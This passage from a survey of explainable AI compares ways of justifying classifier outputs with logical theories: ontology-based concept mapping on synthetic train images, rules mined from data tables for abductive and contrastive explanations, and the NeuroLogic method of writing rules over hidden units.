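| A | 99.72% ± 0.18 | 99.92% ± 0.35 |
| B | 98.71% ± 0.31 | 99.83% ± 0.76 |
| C | 99.33% ± 0.32 | 99.52% ± 1.52 |

All the scores are high, but the networks are so accurate that a theory simply true of trains would score almost as well. The slightly lower fidelity could mean either that the theory misdescribes the network or that a mapping network supplied a wrong fact to a good theory, and these can't be distinguished from the score alone.

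The choice of concepts made the task easier too. Type A consists of war trains and empty trains, and both concepts were on the list. In another test, Ferreira and colleagues gave DL-Learner only the six kinds of train used in the written definitions. It recovered all three definitions and agreed with the true types on 100% of the pictures. But each correct answer was a pair chosen from six concepts, and there are only 15 such pairs. The result shows that the procedure works when somebody has already supplied the right vocabulary, and choosing that vocabulary is a large part of writing an ontology.

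### Building the types from wagons

A harder test offered ten concepts about wagons, such as "has a reinforced car", "has at least two freight wagons" and "has at least three wagons". No concept on this list corresponds to half of a written definition, so the learner had to construct more of the theory itself. The most frequent results, in words, were:

- **Type A:** the train has a passenger car or no freight wagon, and it also has a reinforced car or no passenger car.
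- **Type B:** the train has a long passenger car, or it has at least three wagons of which at least two carry freight.
- **Type C:** the train has an empty wagon, and it also has either no long wagon at all or at least three wagons including a passenger car.

The definition of type A is hard to read but correct for every picture in the dataset. If the train has a passenger car, the second condition requires a reinforced car, so it is a war train. If it has no passenger car, the first condition rules out freight, so all its wagons are empty. Two theories can classify every train identically but give a reader very different impressions of type A.

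The other two definitions are wrong in some cases. A train with two short passenger cars and nothing else is of type B, but the induced definition rejects it. A single short empty wagon is not of type C, but the induced definition accepts it. Such trains are uncommon enough that the scores stay high:

| Main network | Agreement with the network | Agreement with the true types |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94.55% ± 10.14 | 94.44% ± 11.12 |
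| B | 97.50% ± 0.52 | 96.73% ± 1.18 |
| C | 98.16% ± 0.36 | 99.02% ± 0.56 |

The spread for network A is about ten points. The most frequent definition makes no errors on correct facts, so some of the other runs must have produced much worse definitions. An auditor who ran the procedure only once could get one of those.

### Poor concepts and poor readings

If the available concepts are unsuitable, the theories should get worse. Ferreira and colleagues checked this with 20 random sets of five concepts from the ontology. Fidelity fell to 72.6% on average, and agreement with the true types fell to 71.9%.

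One such set had concepts for long wagons, passenger cars, long freight trains and trains of three or more wagons, but none for reinforced or empty ones. For type A, DL-Learner returned ⊤, which means that every train is of type A. This was right about half the time, as expected if half the test pictures were of type A. Such a failure is at least easy to notice. With the same set, the theory for network B reached a fidelity of 92.5%, so a set of concepts that is useless for one network can be nearly sufficient for another.

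The drop shows that high fidelity isn't guaranteed, but because both scores fell together, it doesn't establish that the better theories describe the networks rather than the trains.

Ferreira and colleagues also varied the number of labelled pictures used to train the mapping networks, from 50 to 1,200, and kept everything else the same. The mapping networks' average accuracy in reading the concepts had a correlation of 0.82 with the theory's fidelity, so it accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in fidelity (0.82² ≈ 0.67). A theory's low fidelity may therefore come from inaccurate mapping networks, which are worth checking before concluding that the train classifier follows no simple rule.

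### The traffic signals

None of these tests can distinguish a theory of the trains from a theory of the network. To do so, Ferreira and colleagues built a task that a network can solve in different ways. They added four traffic signals to each picture, one near each corner. A signal is on if it contains a symbol, and the main network must detect whether any signal is on. In these pictures, at least one signal in the top row is on exactly when at least one in the bottom row is on.

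As a result, two definitions are correct for every picture:

- On ≡ TopLeftOn ⊔ TopRightOn
- On ≡ BottomLeftOn ⊔ BottomRightOn

A network can learn the task from the top row, the bottom row, or a mixture of both, and its answers on these pictures won't show which. Ferreira and colleagues trained 50 main networks, each at least 90% accurate, and induced a theory for each in two ways.

In the first version, the facts about the four signals came from the dataset's labels, and DL-Learner produced the bottom-row definition for all 50 networks. This should be expected, because the labels are the same for every network and the networks' answers differ little. The two definitions fit equally well and are equally short, so the choice between them must depend on something unrelated to the network, such as the order in which DL-Learner tries the concepts. The theory is true of the pictures and would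 have high fidelity to any of the networks, including one that ignores the bottom row.

In the second version, the facts came from mapping networks, and the theories differed:

| Induced theory | Share of the 50 networks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Top row only | 22% | 11 |
| Bottom row only | 42% | 21 |
| Other combinations | 36% | 18 |

The difference arises because a network can discard information that it doesn't use. If a main network responds only to the bottom row, its activations reveal whether the top row has a signal on, since the two rows always agree about that, but not which one. If half of the pictures have signals on, and the top row in those pictures shows left only, right only and both equally often, the best guess is that the top-left signal is on whenever any signal is on. This guess is right for all the pictures with no signal on and for two-thirds of the rest, so its accuracy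 is 83%. The concept would miss the 90% threshold, and DL-Learner would have to define "on" without it.

The 11 top-row theories are the clearest evidence that the method detects something about the individual network. DL-Learner chose the bottom row every time the facts came from the labels, so facts from the activations must have changed its choice. The 21 bottom-row theories are harder to interpret because, if a network encoded all four signals, both definitions would fit its activations about equally well and DL-Learner could still choose the bottom row. The 42% figure may therefore include networks that use both rows.

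For the remaining 18 networks, DL-Learner found neither of the two simple definitions. Some of these networks may combine signals from both rows. Others may use just one row but have a mapping network that fell slightly short of the threshold, so DL-Learner used a signal from the other row instead. This substitute can still score well. If all combinations of signals are equally common, "top left or bottom right" misses only one in nine of the pictures with signals on, or about 6% of all pictures. An unusual theory could therefore result from either an unusual network or a mapping network that missed the threshold.

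One could check any of these theories by showing the network a picture the dataset never contains, with a signal on in the top row and none in the bottom row. A network that uses only the bottom row should answer no.

### Readable but not used

A mapping network could read LongTrain from network C, but this doesn't show whether network C uses the concept. A concept that the network doesn't use can be hard to read, as the traffic signals show, but it can also be easy to read.

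The definitions explain why length and type C are correlated. A mixed train needs three different wagons, so it is always long. A rural train has at least two wagons and is also long if it has three or more. The only type C trains that are not long have exactly two short wagons, one loaded and one empty. A network could therefore use length as a clue to type C. But it could also represent length only as a by-product of detecting several different wagons, and a mapping network would work equally well in both cases.

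Inducing a theory offers some protection, since DL-Learner includes a concept only if it improves the fit. The definition for network C doesn't include length, but the network may still use it. "Mixed or rural" already matches the network's answers on more than 99% of the pictures, so even if length influenced the rest, adding it might improve the fit too little to justify a longer definition. A preference for short definitions can therefore hide a rare but important bias.

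Better evidence comes from changing the activations and observing the network's answer. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite proposed a way to do this in *On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception* (2023) and presented a version with fuller tests in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network* (October 2025). They take 200 pictures that show a concept and 200 that do not, and look for neurons whose activations hardly overlap between the two groups. To make the main network respond as if the concept were present, they set each of those neurons to its median activation on the pictures that show the concept. To simulate its absence, they use the median from the other pictures.

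Suppose a train has a passenger car but no reinforced car, and network A correctly says that it isn't of type A. If the network uses the concept "reinforced car" as the ontology does, adding that concept should turn the answer into a yes. Adding it to a freight train with no passengers should change nothing. This second kind of case matters because it guards against simply pushing the output towards yes. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested both kinds on network A, and the table gives the share of pictures on which the answer was as the ontology predicts:

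| Concept | Neurons changed | Added, answer should stay | Added, answer should change | Removed, answer should stay | Removed, answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | 14 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Has a passenger car | 21 | 98.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% | 91.0% |
| Has a reinforced car | 18 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 92.0% |
| War train | 11 | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

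These changes are very small for a network of about two million neurons. They show that the selected activations affect the answer in the way the axioms predict, which is a much stronger result than being able to read a concept from those activations.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite chose how many neurons to change by checking, on separate validation pictures, which number best produced the answers the ontology predicts. The neurons were therefore selected partly because they make the ontology look right. The selection still works on new pictures, but the network may normally use other neurons as well.

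One could apply the same test to an induced theory, using its predictions instead of the written ontology's. For LongTrain in network C, one would remove the concept from pictures of long type C trains and check whether the network still accepted them. The results above do not answer that question because they concern network A. Until someone has tested an induced theory's concepts in this way, the theory remains subject to De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's 2021 caveat that a justification may be only a plausible account of the network's answer.

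### The cost of labels

Mapping networks need fewer labels than training a new image classifier for every concept, but they still need some. With eleven concepts and 800 training pictures, someone must supply 8,800 yes-or-no labels, not counting any for testing. In a 2023 seminar review of the method, Matthias Fulde objects that large modern networks distinguish thousands of concepts, and that even experts may not know which ones to label. He expects the method to suit narrow applications, such as particular medical diagnoses or manufacturing tasks, unless the labelling can be automated.

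In 2022, Leite and colleagues described the method as applicable even with few labelled pictures. But using fewer labels can make the mapping networks less accurate, and less accurate networks tend to produce less faithful theories (the correlation is 0.82).

XTRAINS also hides some of the labelling work, because its labels came partly from the image generator and partly from reasoning with the written ontology. The label LongTrain, for example, follows from the axiom about two long wagons or three wagons of any length. Ferreira and colleagues removed the ontology from the learner's input, but the labels for its concepts still depended on it. In a domain with no ontology, somebody labelling pictures as "war train" would first have to decide what a war train is. The test with wagon concepts is closer to that situation, because a person can count wagons or spot a reinforced wall without any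 theory of train types.

*Justifying the Output of Neural Networks by Guiding the Training with Ontologies* (Patronilo, 2025) describes an alternative that avoids concept labels, in which a new network is trained in two parts. One part identifies concepts in the picture, and the other uses them to solve the task. However, this method needs an ontology from the start, and it explains the new network rather than one already in use.

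### Choosing activations and moving to real pictures

Fulde also points out that a mapping network can't take in every activation of a large network, and criticises Ferreira and colleagues for not saying how to choose among them. The choice matters because an early layer, for example, may respond to lines and curves but contain nothing that corresponds to a wing. Input Reduce partly solves this problem by searching layer by layer, without prior knowledge of where a concept is. But it has to train mapping networks repeatedly, so the computation it needs grows with the size of the main network and the number of concepts.

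His most serious objection is that the trains in the pictures consist of a limited set of clearly distinct parts, which helps both the main networks and the mapping networks reach accuracies that are rare on photographs. With less accurate readings, some concepts would fall below the 90% threshold and the rest would produce more false facts. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite themselves warned in 2021 that less controlled settings could lead to incorrect, missing or inconsistent justifications.

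A practical reason for using synthetic trains is that judging an induced theory requires pictures labeled with many concepts and a trustworthy account of how those concepts determine the answer. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite say that no popular benchmark offers both. Their 2025 work includes tests on two real-world datasets with a more limited set of concepts. But those tests concern changing a network's activations and don't show whether DL-Learner could recover a faithful theory from the noisier facts that photographs would provide.

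## Mining rules from a data table to support formal explanations

The train method needed people to label hundreds of pictures before it could read any concepts. In a data table, each column already has a name people understand, such as "occupation" or "marital status". But the table contains no general rules relating the columns, for example that every husband is married. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) mine such rules from the table and use them as the background theory for explanations with a formal guarantee.

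### Abductive and contrastive explanations

The method applies to classifiers that can be translated exactly into logic, such as decision lists, boosted trees and small binarised neural networks. The classifier's logic links an input to its predicted class, and the axioms describe only which inputs can occur, whereas in the train example the axioms linked the facts about a picture to its type.

Let τ(x) be the class that the classifier assigns to an input x, let v be the input to explain, and let c be its predicted class. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. Formally, it is a set X of features such that

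- for every x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then τ(x) = c,

and no proper subset of X has this property. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features whose change can alter the prediction. It is a set Y of features such that

- for some x, xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and τ(x) ≠ c,

again with no proper subset that would do. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise one could alter the prediction without touching any of the values that supposedly guarantee it.

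Yu and colleagues illustrate both with a simplified version of *adult*, a well-known census dataset used to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000. One record describes a married man with a high-school education who works in sales for 40 to 45 hours a week and whose "relationship" is listed as "husband". A small boosted-tree model adds the weights from three trees, 0.1063 + 0.0707 − 0.0128 = 0.1642, and predicts a high income because the total is positive. If he worked in service instead, the second weight would be −0.2231 and the total would be −0.1296, which would change the prediction. (Yu and colleagues give the total as −0.0982, which has the same sign.) {Occupation} is therefore a contrastive explanation, as are {Education}, {Status} (marital status) and {Relationship}. The only abductive explanation is {Education, Status, Occupation, Relationship}.

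### Inputs that cannot occur

"For every x" covers every combination of values, including a husband who has never married. The abductive explanation has to include Status only to exclude such people, so it is longer than necessary. According to the contrastive explanation {Status}, the prediction would change if the man stopped being married but remained a husband, which is impossible.

Impossible inputs can far outnumber possible ones. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, studied a dataset of patients with head injuries, in which five variables have 7, 4, 6, 5 and 3 categories. The usual encoding turns each category into a yes-or-no feature. The 25 features have 2²⁵ combinations, about 33.6 million, but only 7 × 4 × 6 × 5 × 3 = 2,520 of these assign exactly one category to each variable.

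For one patient, the abductive explanation found without accounting for the encoding had four conditions: not in age group 6, not in age group 7, motor response in category 5, and pupils in category 1. Once Gorji and Rubin added the constraint that each patient has exactly one age group, "in age group 1" could replace the two age conditions. They prove that, for any constraint, every explanation found without it contains one that is valid with it, so adding a constraint never makes the shortest explanation longer.

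The constraint has to enter the formula as a condition. Gorji and Rubin explain the statement "if the input is possible, the answer is positive". An explanation of "the input is possible and the answer is positive", which seems just as natural a choice, also has to prove that the input is possible. For the same patient, that version produced a single explanation that listed a value for each of the 25 category features.

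Encoding constraints are true by construction, and anyone who knows a game's rules can write them down. Gorji and Rubin assume that the constraints are available from sources like these. For most tables, though, nobody had written down the relations between the columns, so Yu and colleagues set out to extract them automatically.

### Mining the rules

Their example uses six records, shown here without the income column:

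| Education | Status | Occupation | Relationship | Sex | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | Married | Sales | Husband | Male | 40 to 45 |
| Bachelor's | Married | Sales | Wife | Female | Up to 40 |
| Master's | Married | Professional | Wife | Female | 45 or more |
| Master's | Married | Professional | Wife | Female | Up to 40 |
| Dropout | Separated | Service | Not in family | Male | Up to 40 |
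| Dropout | Never married | Blue-collar | Unmarried | Male | 45 or more |

The procedure is as follows:

1. Drop the class column, so that the rules relate the features only to each other.
2. Pick one value of one feature, such as Status = Married, and treat it as if it were the class to predict.
3. Find a rule that concludes this value from other features, has no exception in the table, and contains no unnecessary condition.
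4. Record the rule, block it, and search for another until none remain or the search reaches a limit.
5. Repeat for the other values and features.

Step 3 uses a MaxSAT solver. An ordinary SAT solver looks for a way to make every clause in a logical formula true. A MaxSAT solver must satisfy only the clauses marked as hard, and it satisfies as many of the other, soft clauses as possible. The hard clauses can therefore ensure that the rules have no exceptions, while the soft ones favour short rules. With Status as the target, the table yields "if husband, then married" and "if wife, then married". With Relationship as the target, it yields "if married and male, then husband" and "if married and female, then wife".

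Rules with different targets can be logically equivalent. The clause "not married, or not male, or husband" can be written as three rules: "if married and male, then husband", "if married and not a husband, then female", and "if male and not a husband, then not married". In general, a clause with k parts can appear as k different rules. To avoid finding the same clause again, the program gives the solver the clause for each rule it has already recorded.

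A table can still have thousands of rules, most of which never shorten an explanation. The user can therefore limit the number of rules, the running time, the length of a rule, or its support, which is the number of records that match it.

### Explanations with the rules added

Let φ(x) mean that x satisfies all the mined rules. The condition for an abductive explanation becomes

- for every x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X and φ(x) holds, then τ(x) = c,

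and the condition for a contrastive explanation becomes

- for some x, xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, φ(x) holds, and τ(x) ≠ c.

Now suppose φ contains only the rule "if husband, then married". If we fix the census man's education, occupation and relationship and let everything else vary, every permitted x still has the status "married", because its relationship is "husband". All four original values therefore hold and the prediction follows, so the abductive explanation shrinks to {Education, Occupation, Relationship}. {Status} is no longer a contrastive explanation, because changing it alone would break the rule, but the other three remain.

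In other cases a contrastive explanation grows. Yu and colleagues give a second classifier, a decision list that applies the first rule whose condition holds:

1. If the person is married, predict a high income.
2. Otherwise, if the person is male and not a husband, predict a low income.
3. Otherwise, predict a high income.

The man in the fifth record is separated and not in a family, so he gets a low prediction. Without background rules, the abductive explanation is {Status, Relationship, Sex}, and changing any one of the three is enough to alter the prediction. With two rules that hold throughout the table, "if male and not in a family, then separated" and "if husband, then married", {Relationship, Sex} becomes sufficient. He can no longer marry and stay outside a family, or become a husband and stay separated, so Status and Relationship have to change together. Yu and colleagues derive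 this joint change, {Status, Relationship}, from the first rule alone, but the second rule is also needed because the first would still allow him to become a separated husband, which changes the prediction by itself.

The rules leave fewer inputs that could refute an abductive explanation, so they can only make it easier to guarantee a prediction. They also leave fewer inputs that could demonstrate a contrastive explanation, so every contrastive explanation found with the rules contains one found without them.

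The rules can also introduce explanations that make little sense as accounts of the classifier. In an example from the same paper, a classifier outputs 1 when at least two of three features a, b and c are 1, and the input is a = 1, b = 1, c = 0. Without rules, the explanation is {a, b}. Suppose a and b are both 1 whenever c is 0. Then {c} becomes an abductive explanation because c = 0 guarantees the other two values, even though a zero never counts towards an output of 1 in this classifier.

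*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) calls such explanations superfluous and shows that there can be exponentially many. In one example, the classifier returns the value of the last feature, and a constraint makes this feature 1 exactly when at least half of the other features are 1. With 21 features, an input of all ones has the explanation that the last feature is 1 and 184,756 others, one for each choice of ten features from the first twenty.

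They compare the possible inputs that each explanation covers and discard an explanation if another covers all the same inputs and more. In the example with three features, c = 0 covers one possible input, while a = 1 covers that input and two others, so they discard {c}. This comparison makes the computation harder. To check an ordinary abductive explanation, a solver only has to search for one input that refutes it. For the new test, the solver also has to check, for every rival explanation, whether some input refutes that rival. The first problem is co-NP-complete and the second is Π₂ᴾ-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

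### Shorter explanations and longer contrasts

Yu and colleagues tested their method on 24 public datasets. They divided numerical features into four, five or six intervals, which gave 62 versions in total. They trained three kinds of model on each version: a decision list, a boosted-tree model with 25 trees per class, and binarised neural networks. Average test accuracy was between 76% and 80%.

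Mining with no limit on rule length found an average of 2,116 rules per table. Restricting rules to five parts, counting the conclusion, still left 1,964. The search took less than 30 seconds on 59 of the 62 tables and under 50 minutes on the other three. Eclat, a standard program for mining association rules, processed only 58 of the tables. It also returned more rules, because it can't express "not" and has to list the alternatives separately.

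The following table gives the average length of the shortest abductive explanation without and with the mined rules, on four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Decision list | Boosted trees | Binarised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| compas | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| recidivism | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

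Some individual explanations shrank much further, from 17 features to 2 in one case, but contrastive explanations grew longer. On *adult*, their average length rose from 1.00 to 1.60 features for the decision list and from 1.10 to 2.13 for the boosted trees. On other datasets, the shortest contrastive explanation sometimes grew from one feature to 14 or 15. Many of the one-feature changes must therefore have produced inputs unlike anything in the data.

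The rules had little effect on speed. An abductive explanation of a binarised network took 152 milliseconds on average with the rules and 196 without them, and one of boosted trees took 82 milliseconds with the rules and 80 without them. Contrastive explanations took somewhat longer with the rules, and the slowest average was 199 milliseconds.

### Reassessing LIME, SHAP and Anchor

Most popular explanation tools offer no guarantee. LIME and SHAP assign each feature a weight for its influence on a prediction, and Anchor returns an if-then rule. All three work by sampling inputs near the one they explain. Earlier research had checked their output with solvers and found that it often failed to guarantee the prediction. Yu and colleagues suspected that some of these failures involved impossible inputs, so they repeated the check with the mined rules in place. For LIME and SHAP they took the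 features whose weights favoured the prediction. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed, without and with the rules:

| Tool | Decision list | Boosted trees | Binarised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchor | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

The increases are large, but adding rules can only raise these percentages, whether the rules are true or false, because each rule removes inputs that might have refuted an explanation and never adds any. A set of contradictory rules would give all three tools a perfect score. Yu and colleagues therefore claim that the higher figures are closer to reality only if the mined rules are valid.

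SHAP's lead also calls for caution, because a longer list of features is more likely to guarantee a prediction, and most of the explanations that passed, from all three tools, were much longer than necessary. The formal method was far faster than any of the tools on decision lists and binarised networks, and SHAP took about three minutes per explanation on the networks. On boosted trees, SHAP was the fastest of all, taking only 6 milliseconds.

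### When a mined rule is false

The rule "if male and not in a family, then separated" has no exception in the table of six records, but only one record meets its conditions. Many men who are not in a family have never married, and a few are married but live away from home. The decision list predicts a high income for these married men, because its first rule applies to anyone who is married. Yet according to the abductive explanation {Relationship, Sex}, any man who is not in a family gets a low prediction. The explanation is wrong about the classifier, even though the translation of the classifier was exact and the solver made no mistake.

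More such rules can shrink an explanation to a single feature. The only person with a high-school education in the same six records works in sales and is a husband, so the table supports the rules "if high-school education, then sales" and "if high-school education, then husband". If we add these to "if husband, then married", Education alone guarantees a high-income prediction from the boosted trees. But we have already seen that a high-school graduate in service, otherwise identical to this man, gets the opposite prediction. The false rules also remove {Occupation} from the contrastive explanations, so he would not learn that changing his occupation could change the prediction.

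Real tables are much larger, but a rule may still rest on few records. Suppose a rule fails for 1% of the people who meet its conditions. If 50 people in the table meet them, the chance of seeing no exception is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. With 300 people it is about 5%. A program that searches through thousands of candidates will find many rules that hold in the table only by chance. Limiting the length of rules doesn't prevent this, since the rule about men outside families has only three parts. It would help more to require a minimum support, which is the number of records that match the rule.

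Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may fail on unseen inputs, and suggest testing them on further data and discarding any that aren't accurate enough. In five-fold cross-validation, the average accuracy of a rule on unseen records was 99.08%. This figure can overstate how reliable a rule is when it applies, because it also counts test records that don't meet the rule's conditions and so can't violate it. For example, if 5% of records meet the conditions and 1% of all records violate the rule, it is wrong for one in five of the records it applies to.

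Small error rates also add up. With 2,000 rules that each fail on 1% of new records, a new record violates 20 of them on average, although the failures may be concentrated in a few unusual records. If the record we want to explain violates a rule, fixing all its values leaves no permitted input, so the formula guarantees every class, just as a contradictory theory entails everything. The theorems about explanation length exclude this case by assuming that the record satisfies the rules, which a program can easily check. That check can't detect the married man, because the counterexample is his record, and the record being explained satisfies every rule.

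### Reporting the rules an explanation used

Yu and colleagues' main safeguard is to tell the user which rules an explanation relied on. Their program first checks whether the explanation holds without any rules. If it doesn't, the program discards unnecessary rules one at a time, as in the search for a justification in an ontology, and reports the rest.

With the rules attached, the explanation correctly states that if these rules hold, these feature values guarantee the prediction. Checking the rules is also easier than writing a theory of marital status and household relationships from scratch, because almost anyone can judge whether all husbands are married or whether every man outside a family is separated. Someone who rejects a rule can remove it and compute the explanation again.

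How much this helps depends on the rules. On the *recidivism* data, 29% of the rules used to explain the decision list had six or seven parts, and few people could tell whether such a rule has exceptions. Very short rules can be a problem too. On *compas*, 55% of the rules used for the decision list had only one part. Such a rule has no conditions, so it means that some feature always or never takes a certain value. This may be true of the domain or may only reflect a gap in the table, and the rule doesn't show which. Reporting the number of records that support each rule would make this easier to judge, although a rule without conditions is supported by every record in the table and may still be false elsewhere.

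The list of rules is not unique either. If two sets of rules each support an explanation, the order in which the program tries to discard rules determines which set the user sees. A user who rejects a rule should therefore run the explanation again rather than assume it has failed.

### Explanations from a sample

A more direct approach checks explanations only against the records in a sample, without using rules. Cooper and Amgoud define a sample-based abductive explanation as a smallest set of values such that every record in the sample with these values gets the same prediction. Checking one against m records with n features takes time proportional to m × n, and finding one takes time proportional to m × n². The method doesn't require translating the classifier into logic, so it works for any classifier whose predictions one can observe. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses sample-based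 explanations to estimate a more rigorous version of SHAP scores, on the grounds that logical reasoning about the model is unlikely to scale to large datasets and models. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents them as a rigorous alternative to tools such as Anchor.

These explanations are rigorous only for the sampled records. Cooper and Amgoud give a classifier that returns yes if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or if features 3 and 4 are. In their sample of six records, feature 2 happens to be 1 whenever feature 1 is. "Feature 1 is 1" therefore counts as a complete explanation of a yes, but the classifier returns no when only feature 1 is 1. A mined rule "if feature 1, then feature 2" would lead to the same error.

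As the limits on rule mining are relaxed, its explanations approach sample-based ones. If a combination of values is absent from the table, the rule "this combination doesn't occur" has no exception there. A program that added every exception-free rule, however long, would therefore exclude everything except the records themselves. The limit on rule length thus also affects how far the guarantee extends, which ranges from every conceivable input when no rules are added to only the table's records when all of them are.

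Sample-based explanations can also contradict each other. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a classifier that separates mammals from other animals. It classifies a mouse as a mammal because mice feed their young milk, and an eagle as a non-mammal because eagles lay eggs. Each explanation is valid for the sample if no animal in it does both. But a platypus does both, so the explanations together imply that it is a mammal and that it isn't.

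Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, prove that if every explanation consists of values from the record it explains, a method that always provides an explanation must sometimes include unnecessary values or allow such conflicts. They propose methods that always provide an explanation and avoid conflicts, but include more values than the sample requires. An explanation of the mouse might then mention that mice don't lay eggs, so it wouldn't apply to the platypus.

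A probabilistic guarantee could also replace the absolute one. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) describes a method by Blanc and colleagues that only queries the classifier and guarantees, with high probability, that its explanations are approximately right and reasonably short. One could treat mined rules similarly. If a rule chosen in advance holds for all of 300 people drawn at random from those who meet its conditions, one can conclude with about 95% confidence that it fails for at most 1% of such people. If a program instead selected the rule from thousands because it had no exceptions, the rule would need a stricter test or fresh data.

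### Constraints in fairness checks

A false rule can be especially harmful when someone uses explanations to check a classifier for discrimination. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) proposes calling a decision fair if it has an explanation that contains no protected feature, such as gender. The definition accounts for constraints between features and uses Cooper and Amgoud's coverage test to exclude superfluous explanations.

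In one example, a classifier offers a free training course to anyone who is neither employed nor on maternity leave. For a person who qualifies, the explanation without constraints is {employed, on maternity leave}. Maternity leave is a protected feature, so the decision looks unfair. But if only employed people can be on maternity leave, being out of work is enough to qualify, and the decision has the fair explanation {employed}. In another example, a constraint reveals that an apparently fair decision depends on whether two adoptive parents are of the same race.

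Cooper and Bousdira assume that the constraints are known in advance, either from the encoding or from established rules of the domain, and leave identifying relationships in a dataset to later work. Cooper and Amgoud also name learning constraints from data as future research, and would limit it to constraints between a few features. A learned constraint could be wrong. In the training course example, suppose the rule about maternity leave came from a table that happened to contain no unemployed women on leave, although such women do apply. The classifier would turn them down solely because of their leave, and the check would still certify its decisions about other unemployed applicants as fair.

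## Writing rules over hidden units and then naming them

A data table has named columns, and the researchers who studied the train networks chose their concepts before training mapping networks to read them. For many networks, nobody knows in advance which concepts matter, so both the vocabulary and the axioms are missing. Researchers can then learn rules over the network's own hidden units first and look for names for those units afterwards. High fidelity is easier to reach this way because the conditions in the rules are measurements of the network. But readers can't understand a condition like "unit 597 is active" unless the unit has a good name.

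### Rules over activations

Geng, Xing and colleagues developed one such method, which they describe in *NEUROLOGIC* (2025). It takes one layer of a trained network and proceeds as follows:

1. For each unit and each class, find the activation threshold that best separates inputs of that class from all others.
2. For each class, keep the units that separate it best. Each becomes a predicate, which is true of an input if the unit's activation reaches the threshold.
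3. Record which predicates are true for each input of the class. Every distinct pattern becomes a clause, and an input belongs to the class if it satisfies at least one clause.
4. Use a decision tree to reduce the clauses to a shorter set.
5. Ground each predicate by tying it to something in the input.

Step 1 scores a threshold t by its purity:

- purity(t) = (share of the class with activation ≥ t) + (share of other inputs with activation < t)

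A unit that separates the class perfectly has a purity of 2. A threshold so low that every input passes gives a purity of 1, so a useful unit has a purity between 1 and 2.

To illustrate steps 3 and 4, suppose that a class has four predicates and its inputs produce three patterns: all four true, all but the fourth true, and all but the third true. Each pattern becomes a clause with four conditions. Together, the three clauses are equivalent to a shorter rule that requires the first two predicates and at least one of the other two, much like the rules that M-of-N extraction finds.

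Geng and colleagues compared NeuroLogic with earlier methods on four small datasets. The table shows its results next to those of CGXplain, the most recent of these methods:

| Dataset | Method | Fidelity | Accuracy | Clauses | Average clause length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | NeuroLogic | 90.3% | 89.6% | 10.8 | 6.8 |
| | CGXplain | 92.4% | 96.7% | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| MB-ER (breast cancer, receptor status) | NeuroLogic | 92.7% | 92.8% | 5.8 | 3.7 |
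| | CGXplain | 94.7% | 92.4% | 5.9 | 21.8 |
| MB-HIST (breast cancer, tumour type) | NeuroLogic | 92.0% | 90.7% | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| | CGXplain | 89.1% | 89.4% | 5.2 | 27.8 |
| MAGIC (telescope signals) | NeuroLogic | 90.8% | 84.6% | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| | CGXplain | 91.5% | 84.4% | 7.4 | 11.6 |

NeuroLogic's clauses are much shorter, and it ran faster, taking 2 seconds on MB-HIST compared with 285 for CGXplain. The high percentages on MB-HIST are less impressive than they look. Only 8.7% of the patients have the rarer tumour type, so a theory that always predicts the more common type would be right 91.3% of the time, slightly more often than either method.

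For XOR, we know the correct theory. Each input is a list of ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the answer is yes if exactly one of the first two rounds to 1. Two clauses with two conditions each are enough to define "yes", but NeuroLogic produced almost eleven clauses. The extra ones could come from the network or from the extraction, and a fidelity of 90% is consistent with both.

### Sad tweets

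Geng and colleagues then applied NeuroLogic to DistilBERT, a language network with six layers and about 66 million parameters. Its task was to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. They kept 15 units per class in each layer, and the decision tree reduced the clauses to about five conditions each:

| Layer | Accuracy of the rules | Clauses for all four emotions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% | 240 |
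| 2 | 43.7% | 226 |
| 3 | 62.8% | 280 |
| 4 | 66.9% | 245 |
| 5 | 78.9% | 149 |
| 6 | 80.6% | 114 |

The rules from layer 6 were correct on 80.58% of the tweets and the network on 80.59%. Geng and colleagues report only accuracy here, not fidelity. The rules and the network each get just over 19% of the tweets wrong, but not necessarily the same tweets, so fidelity could be anywhere from 61% to almost 100%. It is probably towards the upper end, because the network computes its answer from layer 6.

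To ground a predicate, the program masks one word of a tweet and checks whether the predicate switches from true to false. If it does, the program records the word and its position, such as "sad" near the end of a sentence. For the main sadness rule, the program found mostly words like "the", "of" and "when" in layer 1. The words it found in layer 6 included "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare".

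Some results are less expected. One joy unit in layer 3 switched off 27 times when the program masked "live", and equally often for "ly" and "musically". These words probably come from near-identical posts promoting the app Musical.ly. If so, the unit has partly learned to recognise an advertisement, which an auditor would want to know.

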